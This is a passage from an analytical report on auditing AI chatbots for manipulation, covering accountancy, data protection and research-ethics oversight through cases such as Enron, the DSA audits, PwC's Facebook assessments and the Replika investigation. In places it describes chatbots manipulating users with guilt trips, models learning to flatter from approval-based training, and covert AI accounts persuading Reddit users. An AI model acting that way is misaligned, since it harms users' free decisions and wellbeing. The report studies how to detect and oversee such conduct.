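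ISAE 3000 allows an auditor to rely on an outside expert. The auditor has to check that the expert is competent and objective, understand the expert's work well enough to judge it, and take responsibility for the conclusion.

### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley limits

Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accountancy firms in the world when its client Enron, a Texas energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron had used partnerships to keep debts and losses out of accounts that Andersen approved, and shortly before the collapse it cut the profits it had reported since 1997 by nearly $600 million.

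Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had licensed staff, written standards and expertise. When Carl Bass, one of its technical specialists, objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained and Andersen took him off Enron matters. Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit in 2000 and about $27 million for other services. When regulators began asking questions, Andersen staff shredded Enron documents. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002, and the firm stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm did not recover.

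The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which ended the profession's self-regulation of listed-company audits. The Act requires the partner in charge of an audit to hand over after five years. It also bars auditors from selling certain other services to the listed companies they audit, including bookkeeping, valuations, internal audit and the design of financial systems. By the same logic, a firm that designed an AI company's safety tests should not later audit them.

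But the Act left companies paying their own auditors, and $25 million a year might alone have made Andersen reluctant to lose Enron. Experiments on who pays the auditor suggest that this worry is justified.

### What inspectors find now

PCAOB inspectors record a serious deficiency when an auditor has signed an opinion without enough suitable evidence. The PCAOB (2026) cautions that such a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the accounts were wrong. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency at the six largest US firms, the first four of which are known as the Big Four.

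| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Inspectors choose most of these audits because they look risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. In 2025 they reviewed 64 audits from each Big Four firm and fewer than 30 from each of the other two firms.

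The combined Big Four rate fell from 20% to 8% in one year. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) notes that progress sped up, although one would expect it to slow as the rate approaches zero. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The rate was also low in 2020, at 12%, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025).

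During the same period, however, the PCAOB had its leadership replaced and its budget cut, according to Ellis (2026) in *PCAOB finally publishes first audit inspection reports of Canadian accounting firms*. In 2025 it completed 28 enforcement actions over audits before its chair left in July and only five afterwards, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026). Better audits and more lenient inspectors would both lower the rate, and readers can't tell the two apart from the published figures.

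Even so, nobody publishes a comparable failure rate for AI evaluators. In the inspection reports on BDO and Grant Thornton, the most common deficiencies were in testing estimates and in testing the data or reports that other checks relied on. This matters to anyone hiring accountants to audit AI systems for manipulation, because most of the evidence would consist of estimates and company data.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

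The EU's Digital Services Act is the closest test of whether accountants' methods carry over. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these services to assess systemic risks every year, including serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. Article 25 comes close to a rule against psychological manipulation, since it forbids platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions.

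Under Article 37, each service must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor needs proven expertise in risk management, technical competence, and a record of objectivity and professional ethics, but the Act doesn't require an accountant or anyone who knows about psychology. In the 12 months before the audit, the auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the matters being audited, and it must agree not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. It can't audit the same service under the Act for more than ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result.

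Companies mostly hired accounting firms for the first audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert (2025) reports that EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19, published in 2024. Few university groups could manage work on this scale. For the audit of Facebook and Instagram, Meta (2024) assigned more than 40 of its own people, who spent over 20,000 hours producing documents, answering requests and meeting the auditor. That is about ten years of full-time work for one person, not counting the auditor's hours.

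Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, studied the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The auditors followed ISAE 3000, which gave them five ways of gathering evidence:

- inspecting documents, settings or samples of code;
- observing staff carry out a procedure;
- questioning managers and other knowledgeable people;
- asking outside parties to confirm facts;
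- repeating a procedure to see whether it works as described.

These methods suit a payment approval system, which will probably work tomorrow as it does today, but a recommendation feed responds differently to each user and keeps changing. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as its reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only that the explanations appeared would have found nothing wrong. Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors also simulate users and record what the system shows them, much as evaluators stage conversations with chatbots. In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) examined all 19 first-round reports and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency data.

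According to Albert, auditors reviewing compliance with the risk duties mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risks and had linked each risk to a countermeasure. They didn't generally test whether the countermeasures protected anyone.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts the audit opinions in the second round, which covered 23 services. KPMG is one of the auditors.

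| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deceptive or manipulative interfaces (Article 25(1)) | 50% | 30% | 5% | 15% |
| Assess systemic risks (Article 34(1)) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider how design and algorithms affect those risks (Article 34(2)) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce the risks (Article 35(1)) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

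The only negative opinion on interfaces concerned one platform's infinite scroll and time-limited offers, which shows that auditors can reach a firm conclusion about design. In their comments on other platforms' interfaces, auditors mostly asked for better-documented policies and controls. Negative opinions on the interface duty had fallen from about 26% to 5% in a year. Auditors gave no separate opinion on mental well-being because they judged Article 34(1) as a whole, and it also covers illegal content, elections and fundamental rights.

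The overall opinions are even less informative. Nineteen of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion, although only 6% of the opinions on individual duties were negative. A reader who wants to know about manipulation has to read the opinions on individual duties.

### Declining to conclude

Auditors declined to give opinions mainly because the European Commission was already investigating. EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO belong to an industry group that advised members, in many such cases, to withhold a conclusion on the duties under investigation. The group explained that the Commission may have evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that firms also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. In the first round, auditors declined to conclude on the risk duties for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. In the second, they gave Facebook and Instagram no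 overall opinion.

FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, concluded that X had broken its risk duties, even though the Commission was investigating X's compliance with them. It found, for example, that X treated its policy of leaving borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people as a safeguard, without considering that the policy might also create risks. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties and hired BDO for the next audit.

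BDO withheld conclusions on the duties under investigation, and none of its opinions on other duties was negative. BDO (2025) explains that X itself interpreted the Act's requirements and developed the benchmarks for the audit. Albert adds that the UK regulator had recently fined BDO £6.5 million for faking audit evidence over several years, in a case unrelated to X. Companies may change auditors for good reasons, and some laws require it, but the sequence here resembles Enron's complaint about Bass, and Article 37 did not prevent it.

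### What the Commission found on addictive design

In February 2026, about two months after the second round of audits appeared, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design breached the Act. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Commission said infinite scrolling could put users into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the finding "categorically false" and promised to challenge it. In July, the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding on Instagram and Facebook, saying that their features encourage addictive use, particularly among children and vulnerable adults, according to Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*. In November, it preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of users falling into "rabbit holes" of harmful videos.

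In the first round, auditors gave no opinion on the risk duties of any of these three platforms, so they had not approved the designs that the Commission later condemned. That may have been prudent for the firms, but it left the public without an independent conclusion on the most important cases.

Amnesty International, which is outside the audit system, had already published two studies documenting how TikTok's feed can draw children who watch videos about mental health towards depressive and suicidal content. Dittmer (2026) notes in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* that the November finding closely matches these studies.

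The same problem could arise with chatbots in the US. An auditor of ChatGPT that followed the European firms' practice might decline to give a conclusion on the conduct at issue in the eight states' lawsuits against OpenAI. Whoever appoints the auditor should specify in the contract whether it must reach a conclusion on such conduct.

### ChatGPT's first audit

No chatbot has yet been through one of these audits, but ChatGPT will. The Commission designated it a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, after OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). The Commission classed it as a search engine because it responds to users' questions, including by searching the web, as eMarketer's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU* reports. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit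 and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) says ChatGPT must comply by January 2027. Audits of the first services designated under the Act were published about 19 months after designation, and on that timetable the first report on ChatGPT would appear in early 2028.

The label "search engine" matters because Article 25 bans manipulative interfaces only on online platforms, which the Act treats separately from search engines. Unless the Commission or a court reads Article 25 more broadly, ChatGPT's auditor will have to assess manipulation under the vaguer risk duties. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect many questions about the designation to be answered only as the Commission supervises OpenAI. The Act does not require an audit of a companion app with fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU, regardless of how attached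 those users become.

Some aspects of chatbots built into designated platforms could be audited sooner. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, platforms should not switch AI features on by default or entice minors to use them. Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026), in *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, say that platforms could adopt these non-binding guidelines as benchmarks for the 2025–26 audits.

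### Manipulation has no ledger

*AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) argues that governments should require AI audits by professional auditors who follow set standards under public oversight, as in finance. It gives the hypothetical example of an insurer whose AI system charges too much in certain parts of town. The auditor submits test applications, confirms the pattern, traces it to outdated data and checks in later audits that the insurer has fixed it. Accountancy firms could do much of this well. They can field large teams in several countries, they are used to difficult clients, and their reputations and licences are at stake.

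The insurer's customers suffer a harm measured in dollars, but manipulation has no such unit, and several of the auditor's basic tools depend on one. Ten accounting errors of $600,000 add up to $6 million, but nobody can say how many guilt trips equal one user persuaded to stop taking medication. Auditors also can't sample conversations by value, because chat logs don't record which ones mattered. If they checked 299 conversations at random and found no manipulation, the true rate could still be almost 1%, or nearly 100,000 conversations a day on a service that handles 10 million. Auditors can ask a bank to confirm a company's balance, but users can't reliably report how a chatbot has influenced them.

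The Digital Services Act mentions addictive design only in its recitals, which have no formal legal force, and doesn't define it further, according to a Slaughter and May client briefing. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics' *A diverse auditing ecosystem is needed to uncover algorithmic risks* says the Big Four often lack human rights expertise. The two groups also warn of "audit-washing", in which a paid auditor's weak methods make a company look better than it is.

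Financial auditors could bring in psychologists to assess manipulation, just as they bring in actuaries and valuers for estimates such as the future cost of pensions or the value of a brand. But actuaries share accepted methods, and pension payments show over time whether their estimates were right. In Google DeepMind's study of manipulative replies, experts and lay raters agreed no better than chance on the hard cases, so an auditor who hires one psychologist may only be choosing one side of a professional disagreement.

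Experts who lack an auditor's discipline have other difficulties. In 2018 Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit from Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, and Megan Cacace, a civil rights lawyer. Their final report in 2020 was well informed and severe. But the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* points out that the audit followed no predetermined standard, so nobody could say what passing or failing meant, and that Facebook had no obligation to act on the findings. The company said it would not make every change the auditors wanted.

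### What to hire an accountancy firm for

An accountancy firm is well placed to verify how an AI company arrived at a claim about manipulation. It can check that the company tested the model it released, with the system prompt that customers get, and that nobody deleted or relabelled failed tests. It can trace a published manipulation rate back to the chat logs and confirm that the logs are complete. It can also repeat a sample of the tests to see whether it gets the same results. Few psychologists have experience of this work, and their conclusions would be unreliable if the company had given them a doctored sample.

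The firm should state in its opinion that it covers only the process. A company could follow its own policy and still manipulate its users, if the policy bans threats but allows guilt trips. Someone else has to judge whether the policy is good enough and whether the chatbot's replies are manipulative. If the firm hires that person, the contract should let them publish a dissent, so the firm can't quietly drop them as Andersen dropped Bass.

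Before appointing a firm, a regulator should ask which specialists will read the transcripts, who will set the benchmarks, and whether the opinion will give reasonable or limited assurance. It should also ask what else the firm has sold to the company being audited, and request the inspection record of the national firm that will do the work. The big networks consist of separate firms, so a good inspection result for Deloitte in the US is weak evidence about Deloitte elsewhere.

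## What data protection auditors can and cannot supply

Most of the evidence in a manipulation audit is personal data: chat logs, the notes a chatbot keeps about its users, and the user reactions a company collects to train its model. Data protection specialists routinely trace such records, and those who work as regulators can force a company to hand them over. One regulator has investigated a companion chatbot. But these specialists mostly check what a company does with people's data, and a chatbot can manipulate someone without storing anything about them.

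### Four different jobs

A data protection officer works for the company. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires public bodies to appoint one, as well as companies whose main business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale. Article 37 requires expert knowledge of data protection law and practice, but no licence or exam. Under Article 39, the officer advises the company, monitors its compliance and deals with the regulator. Article 38 (GDPR.eu, *Art. 38 GDPR Position of the data protection officer*) forbids the company from telling the officer how to do this work, and from dismissing or penalising the officer for doing it.

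The officer can still lose the job for other reasons, such as a conflict of interest. CMS's *CJEU issues landmark ruling on DPO dismissals and conflicts of interest* describes a German officer who also chaired the works council. The EU's Court of Justice held that a conflict exists if the officer's other role involves deciding why and how the company uses personal data. By that test, the head of product at a companion app could not also be its data protection officer. Because the officer is the company's employee or contractor, even a well-protected one can't carry out a third-party audit. An outside auditor should still ask for the officer's written advice and find out whether managers followed it.

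A data protection regulator has much stronger powers. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, it can demand information, carry out audits, enter premises and order a company to stop using data. California's privacy agency has an audits division and a chief auditor, according to Ketch's *What is a privacy tabletop exercise*, and its first audit of a whole sector concerns gig-work platforms. Kayo, Chong and Myers, lawyers at Freshfields, advise other businesses to treat that audit as a preview.

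An accredited certifier checks a company's data processing at the company's request and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The certificate's value depends on who wrote the criteria. *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) quotes a security expert who compares one common security certificate to a high jump in which the company builds its own bar. Regulators approve the criteria for GDPR certificates, which avoids that problem. But those criteria cover data handling, so a certificate is no evidence about manipulation.

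The fourth job exists because of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. It often settles privacy cases with an order that requires the company to hire an outside assessor for regular assessments, typically every two years for 20 years. These assessments are usually the most expensive part of such an order, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *You Settled With FTC. Now Comes Consent Decree*.

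### What an impact assessment would catch

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a company to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. The company writes the assessment itself, with advice from its data protection officer, so an auditor should treat it as a claim to test. The steps are roughly these:

1. Describe which data the company collects, why, where the data go, who sees them and how long the company keeps them.
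2. Judge whether each use is necessary and proportionate to its purpose.
3. Identify the risks to people and rate how likely and how severe each one is.
4. Choose measures to reduce those risks.
5. Consult the regulator if a high risk remains, and review the assessment when the risk changes.

A companion app might keep every conversation indefinitely, infer from late-night messages that a user is lonely, and send notifications at the hour when that user usually feels worst. A description of the data would reveal the inference and its link to the notifications if its writer talked to the engineers and didn't just copy the privacy policy. The company would then struggle to explain why it needs a confession from five years ago to hold a conversation today. It would also have to consider what happens if intimate chats leak, and whether it is allowed to profile people by their weak moments at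 all. If it deleted old chats and stopped using mood to time notifications, it would also lose one way of manipulating people.

The same assessment could easily miss the chatbot that told a woman leaving for dinner that her friend had never understood her. The chatbot needs only her last message to produce that reply, so she would have read it even if the company profiled nobody and deleted the chat at midnight.

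A bolder assessor could include the reply in the assessment, because generating it involves processing the woman's message, and the GDPR requires processing to be fair. Article 35 also covers risks to people's "rights and freedoms" in general, and under European guidelines on fair processing, companies should not exploit users' needs or vulnerabilities. But an assessor who listed guilt trips as a risk would still need the staged conversations and experiments described earlier to find out how often the chatbot uses them and whether they work, because the assessment procedure includes no method for either.

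### PwC's assessments of Facebook

The FTC charged Facebook with eight privacy violations, and the company agreed in 2011 to a settlement that became a binding order in 2012. A key issue was the access Facebook gave outside app developers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Facebook’s $5 Billion Privacy Settlement with the Federal Trade Commission*. The order required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an outside professional assess it every two years. Facebook chose PwC, the Daily Herald reported.

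Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users through an app that also collected information about its users' friends. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, dates the collection to 2014–16. PwC still concluded in its report on 2015 to 2017 that Facebook's controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness" to protect users' privacy, according to EPIC (2018), which obtained a redacted copy. PwC gave reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels that accountants offer, according to The Star's *PwC had cleared Facebook's privacy practices in leak period* (2018). The Guardian had reported Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data in December 2015, during the period PwC assessed.

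### Why PwC missed the leak

Gray studied the redacted assessments of Google and Facebook. Both companies had chosen attestations, in which managers write statements about their own controls and the assessor looks for evidence that the statements are true. They also used their own checklists instead of the American accountancy profession's detailed privacy criteria. Google's amounted to seven points, such as having a written privacy programme and employees who work on it. An assessor could confirm all seven without learning where anyone's data went, and Gray found no sign that either company had mapped this.

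In July 2019 the US Department of Justice (2019) sued Facebook over breaches of the order. Its complaint, which Facebook neither admitted nor denied, describes several weaknesses that such an assessment could miss:

- Facebook generally didn't screen apps before giving them data. An automated tool checked that each app linked to a privacy policy, but Facebook didn't read the policy to see whether it met the rules.
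- Facebook relied on punishing developers who broke its rules, but it took their financial value to the company into account when deciding how severely and how quickly to act. It didn't tell its assessor this.
- Facebook kept such poor records that it could not establish where most of the data went after developers took them.

PwC was therefore checking controls that Facebook had described, but the damage happened after the data left Facebook, where there was little control and hardly any record. An assessor who tested the link-checking tool would have found that it worked.

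Facebook's silence about its enforcement only partly excuses PwC. An assessor could have compared the penalties given to large and small developers for similar violations, or registered a test app that asked for more data than it needed. Outsiders can't tell how much of this PwC tried, because the published reports are redacted. Gray quotes another security expert on the difference between checking that a company has a strong password policy and trying to set a weak password. The equivalent test for a chatbot is to tell it you are leaving and read its reply.

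PwC's next report was very different. In June 2019 the firm told Facebook that it could not complete the assessment, but that it would have found the controls ineffective if it had, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. By then the FTC had reopened its investigation and Congress had questioned Mark Zuckerberg. PwC was still working under the same order, which suggests that it had been capable of finding serious faults earlier.

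Ireland's data protection regulator also audited Facebook in 2011 and 2012 and required 45 specific changes, as Gray notes. Those audits were more concrete than PwC's reports, but they didn't prevent the leak either.

### The 2019 order

Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty and accepted new rules for its assessor. Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019):

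- the FTC must approve the assessor;
- the assessor must identify the evidence for its findings, explain why it is sufficient, and not rely primarily on managers' statements;
- Facebook must disclose all material facts to the assessor;
- the assessor can't withhold its documents from the FTC by calling them confidential;
- Facebook can't remove the assessor without a majority vote of a board committee of independent directors, who also meet the assessor every quarter without managers present.

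Facebook still selects and pays the assessor. In 2023 the FTC proposed stricter terms, saying that the new assessor had found gaps in the privacy programme. Meta, formerly Facebook, replied in 2024 that it had "more than satisfied" the order's requirements for the programme.

An attorney general who wants an audit for manipulation could copy most of these rules, but I would change what the assessor examines. This order concerns a privacy programme. An assessor of an "anti-manipulation programme" could spend two years on training records and meeting minutes, so an order on manipulation should also require tests of the chatbot that customers use.

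### The Replika investigation

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data (*Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023*, 2023). Luka blocked the app in Italy. The order followed tests by journalists that pointed to risks for children and emotionally vulnerable people. The Garante observed that Luka promoted Replika as a way to improve users' mood, and that features acting on mood could increase the risks to vulnerable people. This is close to a concern about manipulation, but the Garante listed only breaches of the GDPR.

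The final decision, the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), found three main faults as of February 2023. Luka had not specified the legal basis for each use of people's data. Its privacy policy was available only in English, didn't state how long Luka kept data, and could mislead users about transfers to the US. Luka also had no system for checking users' ages, even when a user said they were a child. The Garante fined Luka €5 million, according to the regulator's press release *AI* (2025), which noted that an appeal was pending.

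The Garante's technical staff tested Replika's age checks and found that users could change their date of birth after registering and that a 24-hour lockout failed in a private browser window. They ran no comparable test for emotional influence, such as how Replika talked to lonely adults. The Garante cited unsuitable replies in its decision only to show why the missing age checks mattered.

Even so, the investigation turned up a training practice that an auditor of manipulation would want to examine. Luka told the Garante that it refined its model using reactions such as "love" and "meaningless", users' ratings of their conversations as happy, neutral or sad, and snippets of chat. Training a model on users' approval can teach it to flatter them. As a data protection authority, the Garante properly asked what legal basis Luka had for using the data this way, but nobody checked what the model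 had learned.

The Garante also had to rely on Luka's own account in places. It accepted Luka's statement that Replika made no automated decisions with legal or similar effects on users, and used it to show that the privacy policy was misleading. It was more sceptical about Luka's impact assessment, which had no date or signature, so Luka could not use it to prove that it had settled its legal bases before the investigation began. Anyone who receives such a document from an AI company should check when it was written and which version of the product it describes.

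The Garante has opened a second investigation, into how Luka trained the model. It first asked about risk assessments, the types of data used and whether Luka had anonymised the data.

### What they can do in a manipulation audit

A data protection specialist should map the data before anyone else starts work. The map should show which chat logs exist, what stored information about a user the chatbot uses when it replies, and which user reactions the company feeds back into training. Without the map, a statistician can't know whether a sample of chats leaves out deleted conversations or a whole group of customers. Whoever hires the specialist can ask candidates to show a map they have drawn of a comparable product and explain how they checked it against the running system.

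The specialist should also decide how the team handles the data it receives. Users tell chatbots about their illnesses, their sex lives and their friends' secrets, and privacy law may limit what a company can give an auditor. A psychologist used to consent forms may never have worked with a million conversations from people who did not agree to take part in a study. Someone has to establish a legal basis for reading the conversations, remove names where possible, restrict who can see them and set a date for deleting them.

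Inspection powers are harder to bring in because they belong to the regulator, so a former inspector who now works for a consultancy can only ask for records. A European data protection authority can demand them, but only for its own tasks under the GDPR, unless another law gives it a wider role. US state attorneys general can issue their own subpoenas, and a former inspector could help draft one. After the Replika case, I would ask for every dated version of the impact assessment, the reactions used in training, and any company tests of how the chatbot responds when users try to leave.

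## What clinicians and ethics committees can and cannot supply

A data protection specialist can find a user's conversations with a chatbot, but a clinician has to judge whether those conversations made the user ill. If the auditor then wants to put volunteers through similar conversations, a research ethics committee must decide whether that is acceptable. Clinicians and ethicists also do other jobs with similar names, so whoever appoints an auditor should check which job a candidate has done.

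### Four roles

Clinicians recognise and treat harm in individual patients. A psychiatrist might notice, for example, that a patient has stopped sleeping, sees nobody and believes a chatbot has chosen them for a mission. Psychiatrists are doctors with several years of specialist training, and American clinical psychologists usually hold a doctorate. Both need a licence, which a state board can withdraw. The licence covers patient care, and no equivalent exists for rating a chatbot's replies.

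A clinical ethics consultant advises hospital staff and families on hard decisions, such as whether to withdraw life support from someone who can't speak for themselves. According to Baylor College of Medicine, the US credential, Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified (HEC-C), requires a bachelor's degree, 400 hours of clinical ethics experience in the past four years and a pass in a 110-question multiple-choice exam. This seems lenient compared with the requirements for other medical professionals. Relias Media's *Task Force Aims to Grow HEC-C Program* reports that the field has not clearly agreed on how to assess competence, though a defender of the programme replies there that professions which wait for a perfect test never start. A consultant could help an audit team decide whether a chatbot may use guilt to keep a suicidal user talking until help arrives. But ASBH, the American bioethics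 society behind the credential, says it assesses how people handle ethical questions in medicine, so holding it is no evidence that someone can run an experiment or test a model.

A research ethics committee, known in the US as an institutional review board, decides whether an experiment on people may go ahead. Such committees have done this since the 1960s, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022). Under the main US rules, known as the Common Rule, a board needs at least five members of varied backgrounds, including a scientist and a non-scientist, and none may have a conflict of interest (Kutz, *Human Subjects Research*, 2009). Members don't need a licence. The staff who run boards can become Certified IRB Professionals, but that credential mainly shows that they know the rules.

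A safety monitoring board watches a trial while it runs. It usually consists of a few clinicians and a statistician with no stake in the result. They see how each group is doing, which the researchers do not see, and can recommend changing or stopping the trial. No licence exists for this work either, so the best evidence of competence is service on earlier boards.

An audit that only examines transcripts may need only clinicians from this list. An audit that tests manipulation on people also needs a research ethics committee, because the test may manipulate them. If the test lasts for weeks, it needs a safety monitoring board too.

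### Consent, deception and debriefing

Under the Common Rule, a committee can approve a study only if the risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and knowledge, and the researchers minimise those risks, obtain informed consent and protect participants' privacy. Consent is the hardest condition for an auditor of manipulation to meet, because full disclosure can weaken the effect being tested.

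US rules let a committee relax the consent requirements if the risk is minimal, the study would be impracticable otherwise, and the change does not harm participants' rights or welfare. But the American Psychological Association's ethics code forbids researchers to deceive people about anything likely to cause them severe emotional distress, so an auditor could not secretly test guilt trips on recently bereaved people. A committee might accept a consent form telling participants that they will talk to an AI system, that the researchers will withhold some details until the end, and that they may leave without losing their pay.

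The Google DeepMind experiments on Gemini involved considerable deception. Akbulut and colleagues report that they told participants in the finance and health studies that they were testing a new AI platform, and led those in the policy studies to believe that local non-profits were partners in the research. Participants could not leave the browser window to look up the invented non-profits. Afterwards, everyone had to watch a video, read an explanation and take a quiz on it. The quiz is worth copying because people often click through a debriefing without reading it.

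A debriefing corrects false beliefs more easily than feelings. A participant can learn in a minute that an investment fund was fake, but someone who has confided in a companion chatbot for eight weeks may be distressed to learn that the researchers had instructed it to make them dependent on it.

Akbulut and colleagues also say that researchers can't justify causing real harm in an experiment, so they measured low-stakes choices. They did not study companionship, romance or mental health. An auditor who needs evidence of significant harm, as Article 5 of the EU AI Act requires, will have to get it mainly from people who already use the product. An ethics committee should find it easier to approve the kind of trial described earlier, in which a random half of participants get a version without the suspected manipulation, because nobody is exposed to more manipulation than they would have been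 anyway.

### When to stop a trial

Researchers should write the stopping rules before the first participant starts. Some rules protect individuals, such as one under which anyone who reports suicidal thoughts might leave the experiment and speak to a clinician the same day. Others apply to the whole trial. Suppose researchers expect two psychiatric admissions among 500 users over eight weeks. If admissions occur independently, six or more would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, so the board might pause the trial at the sixth.

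A board that checks the data often will also see more false alarms. The conventional 5% risk of a false alarm applies to a single check. If the board makes five equally spaced checks and stops at the first significant difference, the risk rises to about 14%. Boards therefore usually demand stronger evidence at early checks. They may accept more false alarms when the possible harm is grave, because stopping a harmless trial does less harm than continuing a dangerous one. The board's statistician should be able to explain this choice to the regulator.

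### Facebook's emotional contagion study

In January 2012 Facebook altered the feeds of about 689,000 users for a week without telling them, showing some people fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts then used slightly more positive words and slightly fewer negative ones, according to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, a textbook account of the study. When a Facebook researcher and two Cornell University co-authors published the results in 2014, critics objected that users had agreed only to Facebook's ordinary terms of service and that the experiment had received no meaningful outside ethics review.

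Susan Fiske, the journal editor who handled the paper, thought a university board had approved the study. In an email reproduced in *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review*, Fiske explains that the researchers had reported that Cornell approved it on the grounds that Facebook filters people's feeds all the time. But Cornell's board had treated the results as an existing dataset and decided it did not need to review the experiment, because Facebook had run it. The Common Rule did not bind Facebook, a private company. Verma (2014), the journal's editor-in-chief, defended publication but was concerned that Facebook's practices may have been "not fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent".

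The effects of Facebook's experiment were tiny, and the company could have made the same change as a routine product test without anyone outside noticing. That is a fair point about double standards, but the users still hadn't consented. Auditors who want to use the experiments that AI companies run on their own customers should ask who reviewed each one before it began, because a committee that approves only the later analysis can't protect people from the experiment itself.

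### The University of Zurich's Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran the secret AI accounts mentioned earlier from November 2024 to March 2025 on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended. The instructions to the AI falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, according to iAfrica. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones.

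The Washington Post (2025) reports that the ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences had reviewed the Reddit experiment beforehand, as one of four studies in a project on using AI to reduce political polarisation. The committee warned that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. But the university said the committee's decisions were "not legally binding".

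The university first stood by its approval, Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports. It also formally warned the lead researcher and promised stricter review, according to a Retraction Watch follow-up. The researchers decided not to publish their results.

Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, call the experiment unethical. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says that study participants are providing a service and must hear about even low risks.

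An auditor could test covert influence on people it recruits, as researchers have done since the experiment, including in the eight-week study of political attitudes described earlier. This weakens but does not defeat the best argument for the experiment, which is that people behave differently when they know they are in a study, so only a secret test shows what AI can do in an ordinary debate. The contract should make the committee's conditions binding and require the auditor to confirm in writing that it met each of them.

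### Google DeepMind's committee

The Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee (HuBREC) supervised the Gemini experiments. Akbulut and colleagues describe it as an internal Google DeepMind board chaired by independent academics. The committee gives numbered opinions on proposed studies. For example, *Recourse for reclamation* (2024), which reports a pilot study with 30 Google DeepMind volunteers, cites favourable opinion 24001.

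Other organisations have set up similar bodies outside the official US system. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) lists one at Microsoft Research from 2013 and one at Google DeepMind from 2019. It recommends that reviewers have no part in the research and no financial or other conflicting interest in the outcome. An employee who owns shares in Google's parent company might not meet that standard if the experiment concerns Google's main AI product.

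Outside chairs reduce this problem, and the debriefing in the Gemini experiments suggests that the designers took participants' welfare seriously. In an outside audit, though, a company committee could also reject an experiment that might embarrass the company by calling it too dangerous, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the committee was right. The auditor should use a committee with no ties to the company and give the regulator that committee's full opinion, including any conditions.

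### The fictitious trial

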